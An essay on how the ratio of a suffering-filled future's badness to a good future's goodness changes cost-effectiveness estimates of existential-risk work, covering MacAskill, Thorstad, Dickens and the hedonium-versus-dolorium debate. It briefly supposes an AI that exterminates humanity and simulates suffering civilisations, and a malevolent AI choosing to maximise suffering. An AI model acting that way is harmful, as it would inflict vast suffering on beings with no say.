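# How bad a bad future would be compared with how good a good one would be: setting the ratio in estimates of existential-risk work

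## What does the ratio measure, and why does an estimate need it?

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which includes any threat of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Extinction risk is the first half of that definition. The standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

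People who want to reduce these risks have limited money and time, and they usually compare their options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom's calculation shows why the results are so large. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

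As Bostrom states, the calculation assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that these values add up. If many of those 10¹⁶ lives were miserable, keeping humanity going would be worth much less, and possibly less than nothing. Some researchers worry mainly about such futures, and call the risk of them s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, following David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines these as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The suffering might be a side effect of a large project, the deliberate work of someone powerful, or the result of natural processes that nobody controls.

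Anyone who estimates the value of reducing existential risk has to say how bad a suffering-filled future would be compared with how good a good one would be. The asymmetry parameter, R, is the badness of a suffering-filled future divided by the goodness of an optimised one, with extinction as the zero point for both. The bad future is exactly as bad as the good one is good when R is 1, and a hundred times as bad when R is 100, in which case even a small chance of it has a large effect on the estimate.

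### How a future gets a number

The scale needs two fixed points, and extinction is set at 0. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount of value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Because that amount is a difference between two outcomes, setting extinction at 0 doesn't require believing that it is neutral in some deeper sense. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares two worlds with the same past, one in which humans die out by some date and one in which they don't, and asks how much better or worse the second is. Every being with moral status counts, including animals and any digital minds that come to exist. The zero point therefore includes whatever happens to other beings after humans die out. A pandemic that killed every human, for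 example, would probably leave most other animals alive.

The good future is the other fixed point, set at 1. In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use what they call a best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go for humanity. Which futures count as best depends on the moral view used to rank them. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who prizes wilderness will put very different worlds at 1. R therefore depends on a moral view both for how bad the bad future is and for how good the best one is. Two people who hate suffering equally will still disagree about R if one of them thinks the best future is much better than the other does.

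A gamble can be used to value any future F that is better than extinction but worse than the good future. Suppose a lottery gives the good future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the p at which the lottery is exactly as good as a guarantee of F. A flawed future worth 0.1, for example, is as good as a 10% chance of the good future and a 90% chance of extinction. Because the comparison is only about which prospect is better, someone can consistently think the lottery better and still think it wrong to impose it on anybody.

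MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the method works only for moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Of any two prospects, one must be better or they must be equally good (completeness). If one prospect is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first must be at least as good as the third (transitivity). Mixing a third prospect into each of two others, with the same probability, must not change their order (independence). If three prospects are ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

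Continuity is the axiom that matters most for R, because a future worse than extinction calls for the gamble turned round. Extinction is now the middle prospect, so it takes the guaranteed side, and the lottery runs between the good future, with probability p, and the suffering-filled future. Find the p at which the lottery is exactly as good as extinction. Since extinction is worth 0,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−R) = 0, which gives R = p/(1 − p).

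Someone who is indifferent between taking and refusing the lottery when the good future has a 50% chance has an R of 1. If they would need a 90% chance to accept, R is 9. At 99% it is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999. Few people have a firm intuition about whether they would need 99% or 99.9%, but the choice changes R about tenfold. Someone who would refuse the lottery at any probability below 100% rejects continuity, so no finite R represents their view.

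Health economists use the same device to value illnesses, under the name of the standard gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the ordinary version: a patient's condition for certain, against a chance p of perfect health and otherwise immediate death. Perfect health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and the condition scores p. Some conditions come out below zero. As Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, explains, these negative scores have no lower limit in theory, but researchers usually cut them off at −1, "rather arbitrarily", because a few extreme answers would otherwise swamp the average. (A QALY is a quality-adjusted life year, a year of life multiplied by its health score.)

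Applying that cut-off to the value of the future would be a serious mistake. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* reports a procedure in which respondents trade years instead of probabilities. They compare immediate death with 10 − x years in a bad condition followed by x years in full health. When they are indifferent between the two, the condition scores −x/(10 − x), which is the formula for −R with p = x/10. Raw scores could fall as low as −39, but a rescaling then replaced −R with −p, which raised the lowest possible score to −0.975.

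If someone finds a 97.5% chance of the good future and a 2.5% chance of the suffering-filled one exactly as good as extinction, their R is 39. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the good future is 1, they value the bad future at −39. If an estimate sets it at −0.975 instead, the same lottery scores about 0.95, nearly as much as a guaranteed good future, even though this person considers it no better than extinction.

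Schneider goes further and wants to abolish negative scores. The scores come mostly from members of the public imagining an illness, and in the British set, 84 of the 243 health states score as worse than being dead. A Swedish set, built from about 45,000 people rating their own current health, has no such states, and its lowest score is 0.34. Part of this objection carries over, because anyone who names a p for a future full of suffering is imagining lives very far from their own and may misjudge them badly.

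But Schneider's case for a floor at zero rests on autonomy, because patients can judge whether their lives are worth prolonging and refuse treatment if not. Beings in a future full of suffering may not have that choice. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, argues that whoever controls the future could plausibly end their own line if life became unbearable, so the lives not worth living would mainly be those of beings without power. A floor at zero would leave these beings' suffering out of the sum without protecting them.

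### A flawed future is still better than extinction

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out, stagnate before reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a dismally flawed way, or reach it in good shape and be ruined afterwards. His examples of the flawed kind include a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, and vast numbers of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. The minds in the second example are still glad to be alive, so that future has positive value, though it might be only 0.1 or 0.01 times the value of the good future.

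Sittler models the expected value of the future as a sum over periods of time, where each period contributes P × N × Q. P is the probability that humanity survives that long, N is the number of morally relevant beings alive if it does, and Q is the average value of their lives. "Existential risk" covers a fall in any of the three. A fall in P or N can only shrink the total towards zero, but a fall in Q can make it negative. If Q is negative, a larger population makes the total worse.

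Anyone who scores all non-extinction catastrophes at roughly zero has therefore implicitly set R = 0, which means judging that a future full of torment is no worse than no future at all. Very few people would defend that judgement. The simplification may do little harm when the chance of such a future is tiny, but how tiny it has to be depends on R, which the simplification leaves out.

Sorting futures by whether humans survive doesn't help either. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* describes an AI system that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. That future is both human extinction and an s-risk, and on a scale that counts all beings it belongs at −R with the other suffering-filled futures. Conversely, DiGiovanni's definition depends on how much suffering a future contains, regardless of how much happiness it contains, so an enormous and mostly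 happy civilisation could count as an s-risk and still be worth more than extinction.

### Moral weight and amount

Two quite different questions are folded into R. One is ethical: how much does a unit of suffering count against a unit of happiness of the same size? Call the answer w, the moral weight of suffering. The other is empirical: how much suffering would the bad future contain, compared with the happiness in the good one? Call that a, the amount ratio. Then

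R = w × a.

The weight w and the relative amount a can push R in opposite directions. Suppose someone thinks suffering matters ten times as much as equal happiness (w = 10), but expects even a very bad future to hold only a hundredth as much suffering as the good future holds happiness (a = 0.01), perhaps because nobody would be trying to maximise suffering. Then R = 0.1, so this person thinks the bad future is a tenth as bad as the good one is good. Someone else might weigh suffering and happiness equally (w = 1) but fear a future engineered for cruelty on a scale that happiness never reaches (a = 100), which gives R = 100. Most people would say the first person cares more about suffering, but the second person's R is a thousand times as large.

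For this reason, a published figure needs checking before anyone uses it in an estimate. MacAskill mentions draft work in which he weights bads such as suffering around 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods, after allowing for uncertainty about ethics. That range is an estimate of w, and it is also an estimate of R only if the bad future would hold as much suffering as the good future holds happiness. If a were 0.01, R would be between 0.04 and 0.1.

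Multiplying w by a can also be used to check a person's answer to the gamble, since both methods should give the same R. An R of 0.1 corresponds to p = 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. So a person with w = 10 and a = 0.01 has to accept that a lottery with a 9% chance of the good future and a 91% chance of the suffering-filled one is just as good as extinction. Many people who find both inputs reasonable will find that hard to accept. Perhaps they were picturing a worse future than a = 0.01 describes, or perhaps they can't grasp how much larger the happiness would be than the suffering. They may also doubt that value grows in proportion to amounts, which the multiplication assumes. The conflict doesn't show which judgement is wrong, but they have to revise at least one.

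The choice of w also affects which futures count as suffering-filled. Suppose the good future contains 100 units of happiness and no suffering, while a mixed future contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. At w = 1 the mixed future is worth (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8, close to the good future's value of 1. At w = 10 the same mixed future is worth (100 − 200)/100 = −1. Anyone who raises w should therefore recheck which flawed futures now have negative value.

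### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

The researcher David Althaus described a closely related pair of ratios. The N-ratio (N for normative) is how much more a person thinks reducing bads matters than increasing goods, so someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 thinks it matters a hundred times as much. The E-ratio (E for expected) is how much more good than bad a person expects the future to contain. Roughly, the more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for preventing extinction. When the N-ratio is larger, improving the future or preventing s-risks looks better than ensuring survival. Althaus proposed using surveys to measure people's N-ratios, but he warned that the same person may give different ratios for different kinds of suffering, so using a single w is a simplification.

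The connection with R takes only a few lines. Count just two kinds of future, good and suffering-filled, with probabilities p(good) and p(bad) if humanity survives, and measure amounts so that the good future holds one unit of happiness. The expected amount of happiness is p(good). The expected amount of suffering is p(bad) × a. The E-ratio is the first divided by the second, and the N-ratio is w. Survival has positive value when

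p(good)/(p(bad) × a) > w,

and multiplying both sides by p(bad) × a turns this into

p(good) > p(bad) × R.

Althaus's comparison and the one built on R are therefore the same test with the factors grouped differently. Althaus groups the amount of suffering with the probabilities, as empirical questions, so his N-ratio is purely ethical. R combines the amount of suffering with the ethical judgment, which leaves only the probabilities separate. His grouping makes it easier to find out why two people disagree, but a calculation that gives each possible future a probability and a value uses R.

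### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show the mechanics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct. If it survives, there is a 50% chance of the good future, worth 1; a 45% chance of a flawed future, worth 0.1; and a 5% chance of a suffering-filled future, worth −R. The value of survival is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 − 0.05 × R = 0.545 − 0.05R.

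The value of survival falls to zero, the same as extinction, at a break-even ratio of R = 0.545/0.05 = 10.9. The flawed futures have little effect on this figure. Without them, the test in the previous paragraphs gives a break-even of 0.5/0.05 = 10.

| R | Chance of the good future that makes the gamble equal to extinction | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.540 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.495 |
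| 10 | 90.9% | 0.045 |
| 10.9 | 91.6% | 0 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −4.455 |

Below about 1, R hardly matters, because survival is worth about half as much as a guaranteed good future whether R is 0.1 or 1. As R rises from 1 to 10, the value of survival falls by a factor of eleven, and the value of preventing extinction falls with it. Above 10.9, survival has negative value. In terms of the gamble, anyone who would want better than a 91.6% chance of the good future before risking the suffering-filled one has to conclude that, on these invented odds, extinction would be the better outcome.

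The 10% chance of extinction affects how much removing the risk would gain or lose (a tenth of the figure in the last column), but not whether the result is a gain or a loss. The break-even value depends heavily on the 5% chance of a suffering-filled future. If that chance were 1%, with the other four points moved to the flawed future, the break-even value would rise from 10.9 to 54.9.

MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10 put R in the sensitive part of the table. If the bad future would hold as much suffering as the good one holds happiness, R ranges from 4 to 10, and the value of survival falls from 0.345 to 0.045 as R rises. If the bad future would hold twice as much, R ranges from 8 to 20, and the value falls from 0.145 to −0.455.

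## How do existing cost-effectiveness models treat bad futures?

Most published models of the value of existential-risk work don't include R. A modeller can leave out futures filled with suffering by giving them zero probability, so that every future in which humanity survives is good, or by giving them zero value. Either way, the estimate is the same whether R is 0.1 or 1,000.

### Extinction as the only catastrophe

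Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high by many orders of magnitude. He models every existential catastrophe as human extinction, for three reasons. Many of the estimates he corrects do the same, and he doesn't want to be accused of manipulating the assumptions. On many ethical views, the value that remains after a catastrophe short of extinction is comparatively small, so including it might change little. Including such catastrophes would also make the models much more complicated. He adds that readers may take his conclusions to apply only to extinction risk.

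The argument that a bad future's value is small enough to round to zero works for flawed futures but not for ones filled with suffering. If a good future is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −10, rounding the bad one to zero leaves out a loss ten times as large as the good future's value.

One of Thorstad's examples shows how much this could matter. The example, taken from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, is a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1% of its current level. They put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life gained, on one of their three estimates of the threat. Thorstad then assumes a 20% chance of extinction per century from all causes together. On that assumption, humanity would probably not last long after escaping a pandemic, so the programme gains fewer years of life and the cost of each rises about 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000.

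If survival is worth 0.545 − 0.05R instead of 1, as on the invented odds in the previous section, its value at R = 10 is 0.045. The cost of the equivalent of one good year then rises by another factor of 22, to roughly $160,000 to $440,000. Above R = 10.9, survival has negative value, so the programme does harm whatever it costs. A correction for bad futures can therefore make the value of preventing extinction negative, whereas Thorstad's correction for background risk can only shrink it towards zero.

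Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has published a more flexible model, in short form as *How bad would human extinction be?* and in full by Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. Each year the world either ends, after which nothing has any value, or continues and adds an amount v. The expected value of the future is the sum, over all years t, of

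(chance of surviving through year t) × v(t).

One unit of v is the value of the year 2023, roughly 8 billion people at an average of 0.85 QALYs each. Muñoz Morán considers five paths for v: constant, linear, quadratic, cubic (which other researchers have used for expansion into space) and logistic (fast growth up to a ceiling). Combining these with different patterns of risk gives 20 scenarios. Reducing extinction risk has finite value in all 20, and Rethink Priorities stresses that this value is astronomically large only in some.

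All five paths are positive. Muñoz Morán mentions negative value only for actions that backfire, such as one that makes nuclear war more likely, and leaves aside interventions that would change the path of v itself. But the formula allows a negative v, and the accompanying code accepts any path. A user could run it once for a good future and once for one filled with suffering, then average the results, weighted by probability.

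Modellers would have to choose the growth curves for good and bad civilisations carefully, because the curves can change the amount ratio *a* enormously before any ethical judgement is made. Suppose extinction risk stays at 1% per century and the two civilisations start out the same size. If the good one grows with the cube of time while the bad one stays the same size, the good one's expected total is about six million times as large, so *a* is about one six-millionth. If the curves are swapped, *a* is about six million.

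Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, released in 2023, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures the value of existential-risk projects in years of human life. In most simulated runs a project makes no difference, in some it saves the species, and in others it backfires, causing an extinction or a smaller catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. These backfires, rather than bad futures, are the only source of negative value. The count stops after a thousand years by default. When users extend it, the average of 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and it takes billions of runs to settle. The swings reflect uncertainty about whether a given project prevents extinction or causes it, not about whether the future is worth having.

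The same tool counts animal suffering when a user evaluates a campaign for farmed animals. But its existential-risk estimate leaves those animals out, even if humanity survives another thousand years and keeps its factory farms. Users also cannot represent work on moral circle expansion (persuading people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings), which might make such futures less likely.

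Rethink Priorities found that the results depend mostly on the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space, while the value of individual lives makes little difference. That holds as long as the value of a life stays positive. If the average life were bad, the result would be negative, and faster expansion would make it worse.

### A separate line for dolorium

The spreadsheet Michael Dickens built to decide where to donate, described in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), has separate entries for futures filled with suffering. Its possible futures include hedonium and dolorium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure or the most pain per unit of energy. A comment under the post quotes the inputs used at the time and disputes most of them.

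| Input | Figure | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the value of hedonium or dolorium, per human brain's worth of energy | 1,000 | Far too small: by the spreadsheet's own figures, insect brains running on the same energy could produce more |
| Chance of hedonium | 5% | None to the figure alone |
| Chance of dolorium | 1% | Far fewer people would want to maximise suffering than happiness |
| Chance that factory farming persists | 30% | A civilisation spread across galaxies could make better food without animals |
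| Chance of spreading wild animal suffering | 40% | No chance at all for wild ecologies redesigned to be happy |

Dickens gave hedonium and dolorium the same size, so R = 1 for this pair. If both futures use the same amount of energy, hedonium adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to the expected value per brain's worth of energy, and dolorium subtracts 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The total is 40, and the break-even ratio is 5.

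In reply to the comment, Dickens made dolorium a fiftieth as likely as hedonium instead of a fifth. He thought it extremely unlikely that ordinary people would choose dolorium, but saw some chance that a malevolent AI would. With hedonium still at 5% and an R of 1, the total rises only from 40 to 49. With an R of 10, it rises from −50 to 40. The break-even ratio rises from 5 to 50, so anyone whose R lies between those figures now gets the opposite answer about whether these two outcomes together make survival worth having.

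The commenter also objected to the choice of entries. Dickens included galaxies of factory farms but no galaxies of happy pets, and future computer minds no better off than wealthy humans today. Leaving out the good counterpart of each bad outcome lowers the expected value, as raising R does, but is harder to notice. Dickens also assumed that advocacy that led more people to care about very small minds would make dolorium less likely. But someone who wants to make the world as bad as possible can do it more efficiently if they believe that small minds can suffer, so more concern for such minds might raise the chances of both hedonium and dolorium.

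Including the bad futures seems to have changed Dickens's ranking of causes. The first version of his model had no way to combine positive and negative effects, so he counted only the good futures, and AI safety came out ahead of animal advocacy. In the corrected version, he estimated the effectiveness of animal advocacy at about 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and that of AI safety at about 10,000 times.

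Bad futures only partly explain this reversal. Dickens had also added some benefits of animal advocacy that he had previously missed. His final figures also depend heavily on how uncertain each estimate is, because he starts from a prior for how effective charities usually are and stays closer to it when an estimate is less certain. Before that adjustment, AI safety was still ahead by two orders of magnitude. The reversal also depended on the value given to the best outcomes. If hedonium has no value, AI safety comes out about twice as good as The Humane League, an animal charity.

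Dickens represents the good and the bad with separate log-normal distributions, which are lopsided curves that cover only positive numbers, and subtracts the average of the bad from the average of the good. He then treats the difference as log-normal too, so it has to lie entirely on one side of zero and can't represent the view that survival would probably be good but might well be terrible. Dickens suggested a two-sided prior as a future improvement, though he didn't expect it to change the results much.

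### Surviving times Flourishing

In the 2025 essays, MacAskill models the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, on a scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

His example has S at 80% and F at 10%. Raising S to 100% adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. In general the second gain exceeds the first by a factor of

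S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

If S is 95% and F is 5%, the factor is 361. If they are 99% and 1%, it is 9,801. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, not how hard each is to solve. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to make progress on.

MacAskill's model accounts for suffering-filled futures under Flourishing (F) rather than Survival (S). In a supplement written with the economist Philip Trammell, he counts humanity as not having survived only if something locks in a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. A future clearly worse than extinction falls outside that band, so a civilisation of tormented minds counts as survival with very low Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell then assume that F is positive overall, "so that it is valuable to raise rather than lower S".

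How safe is that assumption? The odds from the previous section, with a 90% chance of survival and F = 0.545 − 0.05R, give these results:

| R | F | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from raising F to 1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.41 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.45 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.035 | 0.59 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 0.86 | 191 |
| 20 | −0.455 | −0.046 | 1.31 | none |

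As R approaches the break-even value of 10.9, the factor grows without limit. Past that point F is negative, and so is S × F, so raising S makes the future worse. The factor is then meaningless, because one of the two gains it compares has become a loss. Raising F is still very valuable, and if F rises above zero, survival becomes worth protecting again.

The same value of F can also describe situations that call for different improvements. If every surviving future is a flawed one worth 0.1, then F = 0.1. F is also 0.1 if there is a 90% chance of the good future and a 10% chance of a suffering-filled one with R = 8, since 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. In the first case there are no terrible futures to prevent, so all the gains come from making flawed futures better. In the second the good future can't be improved, but even replacing the bad one with extinction would raise F from 0.1 to 0.9. MacAskill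 says that his series is mostly about making good futures even better, and that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values.

Even someone who is confident that F is positive on average can't be sure that preventing a catastrophe is good. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe, the world they saved is 95% likely to be the badly run one, and its expected F is only 1.9%. They note that this figure could be negative, because a world with so much risk plausibly also has more threats and more danger of astronomical suffering.

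A small drop in the badly run world's F, from 1% to −1%, would reduce the expected value of the rescued future to zero: 0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0. The average F, before anyone learns which world was saved, would still be 9%. With R = 10, a one-in-500 chance of a suffering-filled future in the badly run world is enough to lower its F by that much.

In another essay in the series, on why a near-best future is hard to reach, MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative. Under this model, a civilisation that does everything well except that it torments its digital minds scores near zero at worst. A published review of the essays calls this approach a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for instance by spreading suffering wild animals across the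 universe, ignoring the interests of digital minds or punishing wrongdoers excessively.

A workable model has to subtract the bad as a separate term, multiplied by R or something like it. The product of the factors can still describe how much of the possible good humanity achieves. Letting those factors go negative would not help, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a future that was horrifying in two separate ways would come out as good.

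### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule and identifies the assumption it needs, Dichotomy. This is the assumption that the value of the future falls almost entirely into two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move it anywhere else. If Dichotomy were true, there would be no need for a separate figure for Flourishing.

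Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when scenarios divide into "very good ones and very bad ones". The formal definition of Dichotomy replaces the very bad ones with futures of "low or near-zero value", which is a large change when R is high. Suppose one policy leaves a 90% chance of the good future and a 10% chance of extinction, while another leaves the same 90% chance and a 10% chance of a suffering-filled future. Maxipok ranks the two policies equal because an OK outcome is equally likely under both. At R = 10, the first is worth 0.9 and the second −0.1.

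*Beyond Existential Risk* examines three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually converge on a near-best form. The paper replies that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out, so the resulting society could be anything from maximally good to maximally bad. Another defence relies on bounded value, the idea that extra happiness eventually adds almost nothing, so most surviving futures end up close to the maximum possible value.

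The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper leaves this open. Its precise test is whether the best uses produce over a thousand times as much value as the rest, excluding uses with negative value. The claim could therefore pass the test and still not support Dichotomy, because the value of a future without the best uses might be far below zero instead of near it. The paper itself predicts that a few future actors, far fewer than those pursuing the good, will try to maximise the bad.

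Its more general objection is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. The future can then be worth anything between 0 and 1 if some groups use their share as well as possible and others waste theirs, and less than 0 if some produce suffering. If value is proportional to resources, and nine-tenths of all resources go to the best use and a tenth to the worst, the total value is 0.9 − 0.1R, which is negative once R exceeds 9.

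To measure what Maxipok leaves out, the paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x marks the action, and b a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste. The gain from the action is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Following Maxipok amounts to ignoring the second term, which could be defended if only extinction had lasting effects. The paper argues that other changes could also last, since advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and whoever first settles a star system may be able to hold it for good.

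Its main example is a proposed world government in a world where small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. The government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also make society more uniform and more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5% at all times. If the future without the government has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Following maxipok would still mean creating the government, because it lowers the risk of extinction.

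The example includes no suffering-filled futures, and adding them can change the answer. Suppose that without the government 1% of surviving futures would be suffering-filled, perhaps because no one could restrain the cruellest groups, and that the government would prevent them all. Then K_b is 0.99 − 0.01R, while Kₓ is still 0.95. The existential impact is now 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.01R), slightly smaller than before, and the trajectory impact is 0.01R − 0.04. The total is 0.0099R − 0.0301, so the government is the better choice if R is above about 3.

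A permanent authoritarian government could just as well increase the risk of a suffering-filled future, since it might become cruel. If it creates a 1% chance of such a future where there was none, the total is −0.0495 − 0.01R. At R = 10, that is a loss of about 0.15, nearly four times the loss in the original example. Once R is high enough, a change of one percentage point in this risk, in either direction, outweighs everything else in the case.

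These calculations include the suffering-filled future in K, as one possible outcome when humanity avoids catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition it counts as a catastrophe, because a permanent future of torment surely destroys humanity's potential. The formula gives catastrophes a value of zero, so anyone who follows the definition has to replace that zero with L, the average value of a catastrophe. If an action reduces all kinds of catastrophe by the same proportion, L stays the same and the action's existential impact becomes (Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − L). Suppose a tenth of catastrophes are suffering-filled and R = 10, which makes L = −1. With K_b at 1, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth 0.02 instead of 0.01.

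So a higher R makes reducing existential risk more valuable if suffering-filled futures count as catastrophes, and less valuable if they count as survival. Two people with the same R and the same probabilities could report opposite effects just because they classify these futures differently. Specifying which outcome an action prevents avoids this problem. A programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction, which is worth 0 under either classification, so its gain is the average value of the futures that follow, including the terrible ones.

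## How much suffering and happiness could a future hold, and in what units?

Dickens's spreadsheet gave hedonium and dolorium the same size, which sets the amount ratio *a* at 1 for that pair. The best-known argument for treating them as equal is the researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* If Shulman is right, the amount of suffering in a future devoted to it could be about the same as the amount of happiness in an equally large good future.

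### Shulman's argument from symmetry

Shulman starts by noting that life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and that animal nervous systems use only part of that. Advanced computers could run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy, and designers could then strip the software down to whatever features produce the most pleasure or the most pain. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and spent a sizeable share of its resources running such software (hedonium or dolorium), ordinary human and animal life would hardly affect the total amount of happiness or suffering. Even computers built for other purposes would seem to matter orders of magnitude less than the hedonium or dolorium.

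*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists several ways digital minds could multiply well-being. Software is quick to copy, digital minds may need less income than humans, and they could plausibly think thousands of times faster, so one calendar year would contain thousands of years of experience. The same multipliers apply to suffering, so they make both totals much larger but cancel out of *a* if the good and bad futures use the same technology.

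In the 2012 post, the net pleasure in a colonised galaxy is roughly

(amount of hedonium × H) − (amount of dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain dolorium yields per joule. Shulman's default expectation, "by symmetry", is that H = D. Whatever pleasure needs in the way of memory, reflection and decision-making, pain needs too. For two futures made up of these materials, *a* is then just the energy spent on dolorium in the bad one divided by the energy spent on hedonium in the good one.

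This may seem hard to believe, because the worst pains people know are so much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's explanation is that intense pain was more useful for survival and reproduction. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance it had of reproducing. No benefit improves its chances that much so quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it takes weeks to starve, and that a minute of mating produces very few children on average. So animals may have needed pains that motivate more per second than any pleasure does. Evolution also limits pleasure through hunger, libido, boredom and tolerance.

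Someone designing a mind from scratch wouldn't have to copy any of this. Shulman and Bostrom think engineered minds could feel pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad, and perhaps bliss or misery far outside the human range. Shulman concludes that the future looks good to a hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about the total of pleasure minus pain, if the expected quantity of hedonium is just moderately larger than that of dolorium. Quite weak benevolence might be enough to produce that difference.

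Gwern, a commenter, objected that evolution isn't the only reason to expect an asymmetry. He argued that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, so good states may be intrinsically harder to create and maintain. Someone replied that this is true of animals only because evolution attached pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not have that connection. Gwern answered that a mind with accurate information and preferences about the world can be satisfied only if the world is in good order. That seems right for minds that care about the outside world, but hedonium could consist of minds that don't.

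### Does the evolutionary explanation support equality?

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding accepts much of the evolutionary story. He considers whether a powerful person who has a huge number of children gains more than a person loses by dying, but he isn't convinced, because having that many children takes continual effort while death takes a moment.

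Vinding disputes the step from there to symmetry. If evolution explains why human pains are stronger than human pleasures, that removes one reason to think D is larger than H, but it doesn't show that D and H are equal. He asks what justifies the words "by symmetry", and Shulman's post gives little beyond the remark that pleasure and pain make similar demands on a mind.

Vinding also describes a different model of motivation, in which cravings and needs drive animals both towards food and away from fire. What people call pleasure may then be relief, and perfect contentment may be as good as experience gets. On this view, no experience could offset torture. H would be zero, and *a* would have no finite value because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

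His other objections are less radical. People have never felt the greatest possible pleasure, but they haven't felt the worst possible pain either, so our ignorance of the extremes is no reason to think they are equal. Intense suffering was useful to competing animals, and a competitive future might select for it again, even in designed minds. This last point doesn't challenge H = D, because it concerns which minds people or machines will actually build, but it is a reason not to assume that non-biological minds will be free of intense pain.

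Some of Vinding's evidence concerns the moral weight *w* instead. He quotes DiGiovanni, who gives priority to suffering even when the happy experience is clearly more intense. An evolutionary limit on human pleasures can't easily explain that judgement away. Vinding adds that evolution may also bias people in the opposite direction, by making them value survival above almost everything else and so readily accept that happiness makes up for suffering.

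Among other points, Simon Knutsson (2017) replied to Shulman that the two materials could be equally efficient to run but not equally difficult to make. Hardware and software for producing pain may take fewer resources or be easier to build, in which case a group with fixed resources could run more dolorium than hedonium even though H = D. Suppose each project has 100 units of energy, and designing and building hedonium uses 60 of them while dolorium uses 20. That leaves 40 units to run hedonium and 80 to run dolorium, so *a* is 2. Over billions of years, though, the energy used once for design would become negligible compared with the energy used to run the minds.

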